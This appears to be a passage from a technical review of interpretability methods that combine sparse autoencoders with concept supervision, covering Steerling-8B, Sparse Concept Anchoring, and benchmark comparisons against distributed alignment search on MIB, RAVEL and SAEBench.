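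In Concept-SAE, the vision-language model can override the segmentation model. If the vision-language model misses a beard, the mask is removed too, and the tokenizer is trained to output zero for both the score and the mask. The activation still contains information about the beard, and the free tokens can encode it to reduce reconstruction error. A missed label can therefore cause concept leakage, a known problem in bottleneck models. If the existence label is right but the mask is wrong, the concept token learns to represent the wrong part of the image. Ding and colleagues warn that such errors may impose a false interpretation on the network, and that masks suit objects better than textures or abstract concepts.

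El Harzli and colleagues avoid most of these errors because they wrote the prompts and know which attributes each one contains. Labels for photographs need an independent check, and the edited image pairs made by Klotz and colleagues are suitable for this. The images in each pair differ in a single attribute, such as whether the same bird has a solid or spotted breast. Klotz and colleagues checked the bird edits with an attribute predictor and reviewed the failures by hand. A "spotted breast" latent should change between the two images, while the latents for other attributes should not. Neither CB-SAE nor Concept-SAE has results on these pairs.

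## Concept supervision while the model itself is trained

Nearly all the hybrid objectives discussed so far leave the network frozen, so their dictionaries succeed only if they match directions the network already uses. A network trained together with its dictionary can instead learn to use whatever directions the dictionary provides. Matching existing directions then matters less, but evaluations need to check whether each latent represents the concept it is labeled with and how much information reaches the output by other routes.

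### The concept module of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters, trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens by the company Guide Labs. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), it is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64. Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head, the matrix that gives every possible token a score. If $h$ is the activation after the last layer, the module passes on

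$$\bar{h} = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\hat{k}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\hat{u}} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The latents $k_i$ and $u_j$ lie between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ and $U_j$ are their directions. The first sum covers 33,732 known concepts, which have labels and supervised latents. The second covers about 100,000 discovered concepts, which have free latents. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

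To save memory, Guide Labs stores the discovered directions as a product of two smaller matrices of rank 256. All 100,000 directions therefore lie in a 256-dimensional subspace, and the known concepts or the residual must represent any part of the activation outside it. The reported memory saving of about 15-fold implies that the activation has roughly 4,000 coordinates.

The output head is linear, so the score of a token $y$ with output vector $W_y$ splits into three parts:

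$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^{\top}W_y + \hat{u}^{\top}W_y + \varepsilon^{\top}W_y$$

Here is the split for the token "portfolio" with invented numbers:

| Part | Value of the latent | Direction times output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: investing | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known: risk | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Known: cooking | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Discovered concept A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Discovered concept B | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
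| Residual | | | 0.7 |
| Total score | | | 5.5 |

Removing the investing concept lowers the score by exactly 3.6, as long as the residual keeps its old value. If the module recomputed the residual, the new residual would cancel the change, because the three parts always add up to $h$.

For the same reason, an exact split proves little by itself. We could write any language model's last activation as a few random vectors plus a remainder, and the contributions would add up just as exactly. Guide Labs acknowledges that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had no residual and passed only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ to the output head. Guide Labs later compared models with and without the residual and found that leaving it out reduced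 capability too much, so the company kept it and added training pressure to keep it small.

### The training losses

Four losses train the model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{concept}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{indep}}$$

The language modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on masked tokens, computed from $\bar{h}$. The concept loss compares the known latents with labels. Each label covers a whole passage, typically about 150 tokens, and doesn't mark which tokens express the concept. The module therefore computes the probability that concept $i$ appears at least once:

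$$k_i^{\mathrm{passage}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{i,t})$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label. If the latent has values of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on three tokens, the probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.78$. A value of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens also gives 0.78, so the loss doesn't force the latent to fire where the text expresses the concept. The formula also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although Guide Labs describes the labels only as evidence that a concept is present.

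The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply what the labelled ones leave out. If $\hat{k}_{\mathrm{GT}}$ is the sum of the directions of the concepts in the labels, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \lVert \hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}_{\mathrm{GT}}) \rVert_2^2$$

When $\hat{u}$ reaches this target exactly, the residual equals $\hat{k}_{\mathrm{GT}} - \hat{k}$, which is the error of the known latents. The independence loss penalizes the covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ to stop the discovered concepts from repeating the known ones, though zero covariance rules out only linear overlap. In the main run, these two losses update only the discovered concepts, so they send no gradient to the transformer.

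To keep the model from depending on the residual, Guide Labs mainly used dropout, which sets random parts of the residual to zero during training. The dropout rate was 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in mid-training, a second run on 150 billion tokens. In mid-training, Guide Labs also penalized covariance between the residual and the known concepts, and kept only the 32 largest known and 128 largest discovered latents for each token.

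The language modelling loss can cause concept leakage because its gradient reaches the known latents. A "sports" latent, for example, could come to store anything that helps predict the next word. To counter this, training often replaces the known latents with their labels, which cannot carry extra information. Guide Labs did this at every step early on and about half the time later, then reduced the rate to zero during mid-training because a deployed model has no labels to use.

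In the final third of the main run, the independence loss rose sharply as the model relied more on its own latents and had to fill in more heavily masked text. The loss was 1.91 at the end of that run and 1.55 after mid-training.

### Labels for 11 billion passages

Nobody could label a corpus of this size by hand, so Guide Labs built a labelling pipeline, Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. A language model from the company Mistral reads 44 million passages and gives each one 10 to 15 free-form tags for its topic, purpose and tone. This produces about 14 million different tags.
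2. A clustering algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups. The Mistral model rates their coherence, which eliminates about 17,000 groups, and names the rest. Merging near-duplicates leaves the final concept list.
3. A smaller model learns from 2.3 million of the passages to predict concepts, then labels the whole corpus of about 11 billion passages.

A language-model judge rated the concepts that the smaller model predicted for new passages as less relevant than those inherited from the original tags, with average scores of 2.94 and 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5.

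Guide Labs also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw only words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and 55% of their responses rated the words as forming a recognizable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, against 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. The study supports the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but whether they also describe Steerling's latents depends on how well the model learned the labels.

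### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

To measure how much each prediction owes to concepts, Guide Labs computes

$$\frac{|\hat{k}^{\top}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{\top}W_y|}{|\hat{k}^{\top}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{\top}W_y| + |\varepsilon^{\top}W_y|}$$

In the "portfolio" example, this is $(4.0 + 0.8)/5.5 = 0.87$. Steerling's average was 0.851 after the main run and 0.876 after mid-training, which leaves 0.124 for the residual. The figure combines known (labelled) and discovered (unlabelled) concepts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

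Using absolute values can also exaggerate the concepts' role. If the known concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 2, the measure is 0.91, even though the known and discovered concepts cancel out and the final score comes entirely from the residual.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) compares the individual concepts in the known and discovered groups. One score, calculated from the model's representations, centred on 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts and 0.20 to 0.30 for discovered ones, with considerable overlap. A language model also rated each concept from 0 to 10 based on the tokens that the concept promotes most. Both groups mostly scored 7 to 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness. The discovered concepts included British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.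 Because the ratings are based on the tokens a concept promotes, they don't measure when its latent fires.

### Capability and steering

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B, which used about twice as much computation. Its lead comes from mathematics. After mid-training on data that included mathematics, it scored 44.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. On the five benchmarks that don't test mathematics, Steerling averaged 61.8%, while LLaMA2 and DeepSeek averaged about 64%. Models with more training scored higher, such as OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3% on all seven.

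These comparisons mix the effect of the concept module with differences in data and training. To isolate that effect, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module, and found that it raised the loss by a small amount that didn't grow with scale. The largest of these models used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation, so the increase in loss at eight billion parameters is an extrapolation.

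Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's direction to the activations at every layer from a chosen one onwards. It scored the resulting text much as in AxBench, but with only two ratings, one for the concept and one for quality. In the first results, after the main run, steering scored only 1.02 out of 2, compared with 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. For roughly a third of the concepts, the latent stayed near zero however strongly Guide Labs added the concept's own direction. The company associates this problem with rarer concepts. A latent can therefore fail to detect the direction it writes, even when the network and the dictionary are trained together.

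For mid-training, Guide Labs prepared 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens and added two losses. Both losses apply when a concept's direction is added to the activations. One rewards the model for activating the matching latent, and the other rewards it for predicting words typical of the concept. In a shorter trial run, this training raised the steering score from 1.09 to 1.19 with almost no effect on the benchmarks. The final model scored 1.15, about the same as the earlier result for prompting.

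All these results come from Guide Labs itself, but outside researchers can run their own tests because the company has released a version of the model.

### Can a labelled concept be mere decoration?

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect" on its decisions. The post calls this "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model with the same tools that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce the results those tools check for while making its decisions in some other way.

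The linear path partly addresses this objection because each of Steerling's latents, unlike a probe, adds a known amount to each token's score. In the "portfolio" example, the investing latent adds 3.6 points whatever else the model does, so it affects the output.

However, the path does not guarantee that the latent means "investing". Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" latent that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution to each score would still be exactly right, but its name would leave out the gender information.

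The reported concept loss of 0.002 doesn't show that the latents match their labels, because almost all of the 33,732 labels are zero for any passage. The labelling model predicted about eight concepts per passage in its evaluation. If that rate also holds for Steerling's data and the reported loss is an average over concepts, assigning every concept the same small probability would give a loss of about 0.0023. The other evidence on meaning comes from a language-model judge, which rated how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name and gave an average of 3.77 out of 5. As with the discovered concepts, this rating measures a latent's effect on the output, not what makes it fire.

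The module's position matters too, because all the transformer layers come before it. If these layers have already made "Tokyo" the most likely next word, a latent for Japanese cities may fire as a result. Deleting that latent would directly lower the score for "Tokyo", but the latent wouldn't explain how the model arrived at the word. Accordingly, Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head.

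The steering experiments also don't test the latents' normal role, because they add directions at earlier layers too. To suppress a concept, Ismail and colleagues proposed setting its latent to zero. The later method instead pushes the activations away from the concept and lowers the scores of all tokens that the concept's direction promotes. This more complicated method would be necessary if other latents or the residual also carried the concept.

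A more direct test would be an interchange intervention on a single latent with the residual held fixed. If the label is right and the information isn't duplicated elsewhere, the output should change as expected for that concept.

### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Steerling needs labels for its entire corpus, but Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, needed them for fewer than 0.1% of examples per concept, though in a far simpler model. They chose a direction for a concept before training and pulled the few labelled examples towards it. "Sparse" in the title refers to the labels, and the method has no sparse code.

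Their model is an autoencoder that compresses colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five coordinates and reconstructs them. It scales each code $z$ to length one, so every colour becomes a point on a sphere. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss contains two terms that shape the sphere:

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}, \qquad \Omega_{\mathrm{anchor}} = 1 - z\cdot v$$

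The separation term applies to all $B$ colours in a batch and keeps them from crowding together. Because of the high exponent, it affects only very close neighbours. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the sum, while a pair at 0.9 adds almost nothing. The anchor term applies only to labelled examples and falls to zero when the code points along the chosen direction $v$.

For concepts that need more than one direction, a subspace term penalizes the squares of all coordinates outside a chosen set. The anchor and subspace terms also have repulsive versions, which push codes away from a direction or a set of coordinates. The repulsive versions need no labels because they apply to every example.

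Fraser and Wielopolski anchored red to the first coordinate using about 83 deliberately noisy labels among 96,064 training examples. In some models they also pulled vivid colours towards the first two coordinates, which arranged the hues in a wheel.

They then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of the code that points towards red while the model runs:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

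Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write or read the first coordinate. The table gives the increase in mean squared reconstruction error. Before either intervention, the error was 0.00 for every colour listed.

| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
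| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The errors for red are close to what complete removal should produce. If the decoder shows middle grey instead of red, the error is 0.25, and if it shows a random colour, the expected error is 0.33.

Ablation without repulsion also destroyed cyan, red's opposite. The anchor had placed red at one end of the first coordinate, but nothing prevented cyan from being placed at the other end. The suppression formula as printed also removes negative amounts of red, which should damage cyan too, so the experiment presumably suppressed only positive amounts.

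Fraser and Wielopolski added the repulsive terms to reserve the coordinate for red. These terms first pushed every colour away from the coordinate, then weakened during training as the anchor pulled red back. After this training, ablation removed red and left cyan intact. An anchor alone thus gives a concept a known location but doesn't keep other concepts out of it.

For each design, the table shows the most selective model on the Pareto frontier of 60 training runs, which is a favourable case. Across all the runs, Fraser and Wielopolski measured how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage. The average $R^2$ was 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for suppression with the anchor alone and 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for ablation with repulsion, so permanent removal was less reliable than the table suggests.

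*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a forum post that summarizes the research, responds to the "forbidden technique" objection. It argues that the loss gives the model no reason to hide red, because it doesn't penalize the model for representing red and only encourages it to put red in a particular place. This is a reasonable reply to the concern about hiding, but a model could still keep a second copy of red elsewhere because it is useful.

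An autoencoder with five coordinates has little room for a second copy of a concept, and every colour must pass through its code. A transformer has thousands of coordinates per layer, its residual connections carry information past individual layers, and attention can bring a concept back from earlier tokens. Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tested anchoring in transformers. They expect that abstract concepts may need a larger share of labels than colours do.

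## Do hybrid dictionaries reach supervised localization accuracy?

Researchers have mostly tested hybrid dictionaries by adding or clamping a direction, which gives no score to compare with that of distributed alignment search (DAS), so it is still unclear whether partial supervision can match the accuracy of DAS. Existing benchmarks do show how accurate DAS is and how close unlabelled SAEs come to it.

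### The target set by MIB

The broadest set of DAS scores comes from Mueller and colleagues, whose MIB benchmark tests causal variables in five tasks:

- **Multiple choice (MCQA).** The prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it. The variables are the position of the correct option and the letter that the network answers with.
- **ARC Easy.** These are school science questions in the same format, with the same two variables.
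- **Addition.** The variable is the carry in a sum of two-digit numbers. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping the carry changes it from 1 to 0, so the answer should change from 42 to 32.
- **RAVEL.** The variables are a city's country, continent and language.
- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** The variables are the subject's name and position, as carried by four attention heads of GPT-2 Small.

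Most of the tests use Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from the public collections Gemma Scope and LlamaScope. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best one. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. For neurons and SAE latents, a trained mask determined which ones were swapped.

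| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC Easy: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC Easy: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
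| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

The results for Gemma-2-2B are similar. Across both models, SAE latents had a lower average than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and variable, and a lower average than DAS in 15 of them. The exception was the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where every method was close to chance. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues measured the error in predicting the logit difference and reported no SAE result.

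The letter variable is a weak test of localization. Swapping the whole activation scores 100% in at least one layer, so a method can score well there without isolating the variable from the rest of the activation. The position variable is a harder test. In the best layer of Gemma-2-2B on MCQA, DAS reached 93% on it and SAE latents reached 65%.

For the position variable, swapping SAE latents did worse than swapping the whole activation in the best layer, for both models and both multiple-choice tasks. The mask could have selected every latent, which would have swapped everything the SAE reconstructs. Latents that mix variables therefore can't explain the whole shortfall, and some of it must come from information missing in the reconstruction or from a poorly trained mask. A hybrid objective that improved only the directions would leave both problems in place.

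### Variants of DAS that raise the target

DAS is not a ceiling, and Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for its best settings. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the track for causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the mixed features $x$ through a small non-linear network during training:

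$$h = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h)$$

GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler extension applies only the tanh. The gains were large on RAVEL, where both methods were tried only on Llama-3.1-8B (best layer, in per cent):

| Method | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | 79 | 89 | 79 |
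| DAS with the small network | 78 | 89 | 79 |

The extensions thus widened the best supervised method's lead over SAE latents on country from 7 points to 22, but they helped less elsewhere. For MCQA position in Llama-3.1-8B, the small network raised accuracy in the best layer from 91% to 94%. On the carry, the tanh version did no better than DAS. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly.

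Arad and colleagues warn, as Sutter and colleagues did about non-linear maps, that an expressive method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as better localization. The concern may be smaller than it looks, because they describe the small network as active only during training. If the tested swap leaves it out, the swap is as linear as the one in DAS, and the gain comes from finding better directions. The two extensions' similar scores also suggest that the small network's extra flexibility contributed little.

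The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, so higher scores may exist by now.

### Reading a RAVEL score

RAVEL's Disentangle score is the average of Cause, how often the target attribute changes as intended, and Iso, how often the other attributes stay the same. Suppose we swap activations from Tokyo into Paris to change Paris's country to Japan. Swapping nothing scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, while swapping the whole activation scores 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso. Both average 50%, so for cities that differ in every attribute, only the part of a score above 50% is evidence of separation. A swap that changes the country in 80% of cases and preserves the other attributes in 60% scores 70%.

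MIB balances its RAVEL prompts in the same way, with half of them about the swapped attribute. Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored 49% for country in Gemma-2-2B and 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, about the score expected with no intervention.

The floor is higher when the two cities often share an attribute. This matters for *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024), an early comparison of SAEs with DAS. It used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 Small predicted correctly, and trained a mask over the latents of four public SAEs. The table shows the layer 1 results in per cent, including those for the best of the four SAEs, a top-K SAE from OpenAI.

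| Swap | Score | DAS | Neurons | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Country changes | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Country | Continent stays | 93 | 46 | 51 |
| Country | Disentangle | 94 | 71 | 73 |
| Continent | Continent changes | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| Continent | Country stays | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Continent | Disentangle | 96 | 72 | 73 |

The mask over neurons swapped 89% of them to change the country and 12% to change the continent, which is close to the trivial strategies of swapping everything and swapping nothing. If nearly half of the city pairs lie on the same continent, those strategies alone would score about 73%. The best SAE probably did very little to separate the two attributes, even though its score looks respectable beside the 94% to 96% of DAS.

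The other three SAEs scored between 43% and 59% at this layer, partly because their reconstructions lost some of the facts. When the Bloom SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation without any swap, GPT-2 Small got only about half of the facts right. The DAS scores don't show that the subspace works for a new city, because the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities.

### What supervised selection can achieve by itself

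If a trained mask over ordinary SAE latents came close to DAS, a hybrid objective would have little left to improve. The best estimate of the gap between the mask and DAS comes from SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). Its RAVEL test covers facts about cities and Nobel laureates, such as a laureate's field and country of birth. The mask is trained on 7,000 swaps, half of which should change the answer and half of which should not, and scored on a separate 3,000.

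The dictionary stays fixed. DAS combined with a mask scored 0.87 on the same test. In a later study that used SAEBench's procedure, a well-trained SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.72.

Taking 0.5 as the floor, supervised selection closes about 60% of the gap to DAS, and better directions could add at most the remaining 0.15. This estimate is rough because DAS trained for ten passes through the data and the masks for only two, so some of the gap may reflect training time.

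SAEBench also shows that changes to unlabelled training can raise the score. Within the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together, did best on RAVEL. Scores also improved when more than 400 latents were active. The proposed explanation is that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent, as with country and language in the earlier toy example. A hybrid with a weak sparsity penalty could therefore beat a very sparse SAE even if its labels contributed nothing.

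For RAVEL, SAEBench decodes the altered code and discards the reconstruction error, because adding the error back often lowered the score by about 0.02. This matters for hybrids because the swap loss described earlier keeps the error. Keeping it seems to lower scores slightly, at least for ordinary SAEs.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a selection procedure may find useful ones in a dictionary that has learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by holding parts of an SAE at random values during training:

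- With **frozen directions**, the dictionary keeps its random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the encoder's weights stay random, while its thresholds and the dictionary's directions learn.
- With **soft-frozen directions**, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The table gives averages over three training runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time. Probing measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a labelled concept, and guessing scores 0.5.

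| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The probing results support this conclusion, since an SAE with completely random directions and a trained encoder scored within 0.03 of a fully trained one. The RAVEL results give it weaker support, because only the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained SAE, while SAEs with fixed directions lost most of the trained SAE's margin above 0.5.

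Soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. Let $d_0$ be a starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The constraint allows

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

which has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A useful feature is thus nearly perpendicular to $d_0$, and a soft-frozen latent can learn to align with it to a degree that chance would never produce. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted region around any starting direction. This rules out a close match with the feature, but not a partial one.

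Tightening the constraint lowered the RAVEL score slowly, from 0.73 at a minimum similarity of 0.8 to 0.71 at 0.9 and 0.68 at 0.95. The score fell further, to between 0.55 and 0.56, when the directions could not move. Learned directions therefore matter for editing, but a small learned component is enough.

Korznikov and colleagues also report near-ties at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so the near-ties mainly show that swaps don't work at those layers. The facts may have moved to other tokens by those layers. In GPT-2 Small, even the DAS scores fell after layer 7 for this reason.

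A separate experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. Top-K SAEs recovered 43%. Labels could be most useful for concepts that rarely occur in the training text, since learning them does little to reduce the reconstruction loss.

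The random baselines suggest two controls for a hybrid dictionary. The first trains the same hybrid with the same supervised term but keeps the free latents' directions random. If the supervised latents localize their variable just as well, learning the free latents' directions contributed nothing to that result. The second trains a mask on a random dictionary with the hybrid's counterfactual data. If the hybrid scores only slightly higher than this mask, its score comes from the labelled examples and the size of the dictionary, not from the joint objective.

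### What tests of hybrid methods have measured

The table covers the main methods that add a supervised or causal term to a sparse dictionary.

| Method | Extra training signal | Labels needed | Intervention tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues' causal term | The network's outputs for mixed codes | None | Clamping latents | SAEs without the term |
| SCAR | Classification loss on one latent | One label per text | Adding the reserved direction | An SAE without the label loss |
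| G-SAE | Classification loss on several latents | Labels on texts or words | Adding the reserved directions | A plain SAE and four steering methods |
| ProtSAE | Classifier that sets the encoder's directions | Annotations for 77,647 proteins | Activating a latent while the model fills in a protein | A top-K SAE and a linear probe |
| CB-SAE | CLIP's scores for each phrase | A list of phrases | Setting a latent to a high value | The original SAE |
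| Concept-SAE | Existence labels and masks | Machine-made labels for each image | Changing concept scores | A concept embedding model and attack detectors |
| Steerling-8B | Concept labels while the model trains | Machine-made labels for 11 billion passages | Adding directions at several layers | Describing the concept in the prompt |
| Swap loss in an SAE | Counterfactual answers | Base and source pairs | None so far | None so far |

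The last column has no comparisons with DAS, and none of the interventions is an interchange intervention on a named variable. There are also no hybrids among MIB's published baselines, the shared task entries, or the seven SAE designs in SAEBench's main comparison. So the claim that partial supervision reaches supervised localization accuracy is untested, unless someone has since entered a hybrid on the leaderboard.

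The steering results can't substitute for a swap test, because a swap also tests whether the encoder reads the variable correctly. A test of whether text becomes less toxic also doesn't check whether a dozen other attributes stayed the same, which RAVEL's Iso score would.

Härle and colleagues did run other parts of SAEBench on G-SAE, including the absorption test. SAEBench presents absorption as one minus the measured amount, so higher is better. If their table follows this convention, the guided SAEs' higher scores mean that guidance reduced feature absorption. If it lists raw fractions instead, they mean that guidance increased it.

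### The comparison that is missing

In one sense, a hybrid trained with a swap loss can always match DAS. Let $q_1, \dots, q_k$ be the perpendicular directions that DAS has found, and give the hybrid $k$ supervised latents with

$$f_j = q_j, \qquad c_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(q_j \cdot x + a_j)$$

If each $a_j$ is large enough to keep its latent above zero on every input, the constants cancel when the investigator swaps the latents:

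$$x' = x_b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(q_j \cdot (x_s - x_b)\big)\, q_j = x_b + QQ^{\top}(x_s - x_b)$$

This is exactly the DAS swap. However, the supervised latents are now active on every input, so they are no longer sparse and their activity doesn't indicate when a concept is present. A useful experiment would measure how much accuracy remains when the supervised latents must also be sparse and help reconstruct the activation. Training with several values of $\beta$, the weight of the supervised term, would show the trade-off. Dictionaries trained only with concept labels have no such guarantee, because their loss never depends on the result of a swap.

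RAVEL on Gemma-2-2B would be a convenient place to start, since DAS and SAE scores already exist there. A fair comparison would hold the following fixed:

- **Model, layer and token.** Scores for the same method differ widely between layers, so a hybrid at a good layer could beat DAS at a bad one.
- **Counterfactual data and training time.** Both methods need the same swaps, including those that should leave the answer unchanged, and the same number of updates. Programmable Semantic Interventions scored higher than the published DAS results on several tasks, though not on RAVEL, but in a comparison with matched training the two methods did about equally well.
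- **Number of dimensions.** Swapping $k$ supervised latents can change the activation only within the span of their $k$ directions, so the DAS subspace should have $k$ dimensions too.
- **Test cities.** Cities absent from training would expose a dictionary that has memorized one latent per city.

A hybrid trained with concept labels would probably reserve one latent for each country, and the swap would exchange the whole group, turning "France" off and "Japan" on. With 50 countries, the swap would involve 50 latents, while DAS may need far fewer dimensions for the same variable. Comparing the hybrid with DAS at several subspace sizes would show whether the hybrid needs the extra dimensions.

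The comparison should also include an ordinary SAE, preferably a Matryoshka SAE, with a trained mask, and a dictionary built in two stages. The two-stage version finds a subspace with DAS, removes each activation's component in that subspace, and trains an SAE without labels on the rest. It has the accuracy of DAS by construction and still has free latents for discovery. Joint training is worth the extra work only if it reconstructs activations better, or yields more readable latents, at the same accuracy.

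## Do the free latents still discover anything?

A hybrid dictionary that matched the accuracy of DAS would be preferable to DAS only if its free latents were useful. Three claims about them are easy to confuse: that the dictionary still reconstructs activations, that the free latents remain interpretable, and that they represent concepts nobody labelled. None implies the next. Principal components reconstruct activations well but are hard to interpret, and free latents could all be interpretable but represent only finer varieties of the labelled concepts.

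| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction is preserved | Comparison with an unlabelled SAE of the same size and sparsity | Mixed for G-SAE; almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy for CB-SAE |
| Free latents stay interpretable | The same comparison, scored on the free latents alone | Ratings of Steerling-8B's discovered concepts, without an unlabelled dictionary beside them |
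| Free latents find unlabelled concepts | Recovery of concepts withheld from training | None |

CB-SAE provides little evidence about interpretability, because its free latents come from an ordinary SAE and training never changed them after pruning. The closest thing to evidence on discovery comes from Menon and colleagues' causal term. When they added it, the latent for conjunctions disappeared and two of the three artificial languages had no interpretable latents left. The term uses no labels, but this result shows that an extra loss can prevent a dictionary from learning concepts it would otherwise have found.

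### How a perfect supervised latent can be redundant

Suppose a model flags toxic text using one component $t$ of its activation, which is 1 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text. The log-odds that it flags a text are $8(t - 0.5)$. A hybrid dictionary has a latent reserved for toxicity, but two of its free latents have specialised in insults and threats. The table gives each latent's contribution to $t$.

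| Text | Reserved latent | Free insult latent | Free threat latent | Probability of a flag | Probability without the reserved latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

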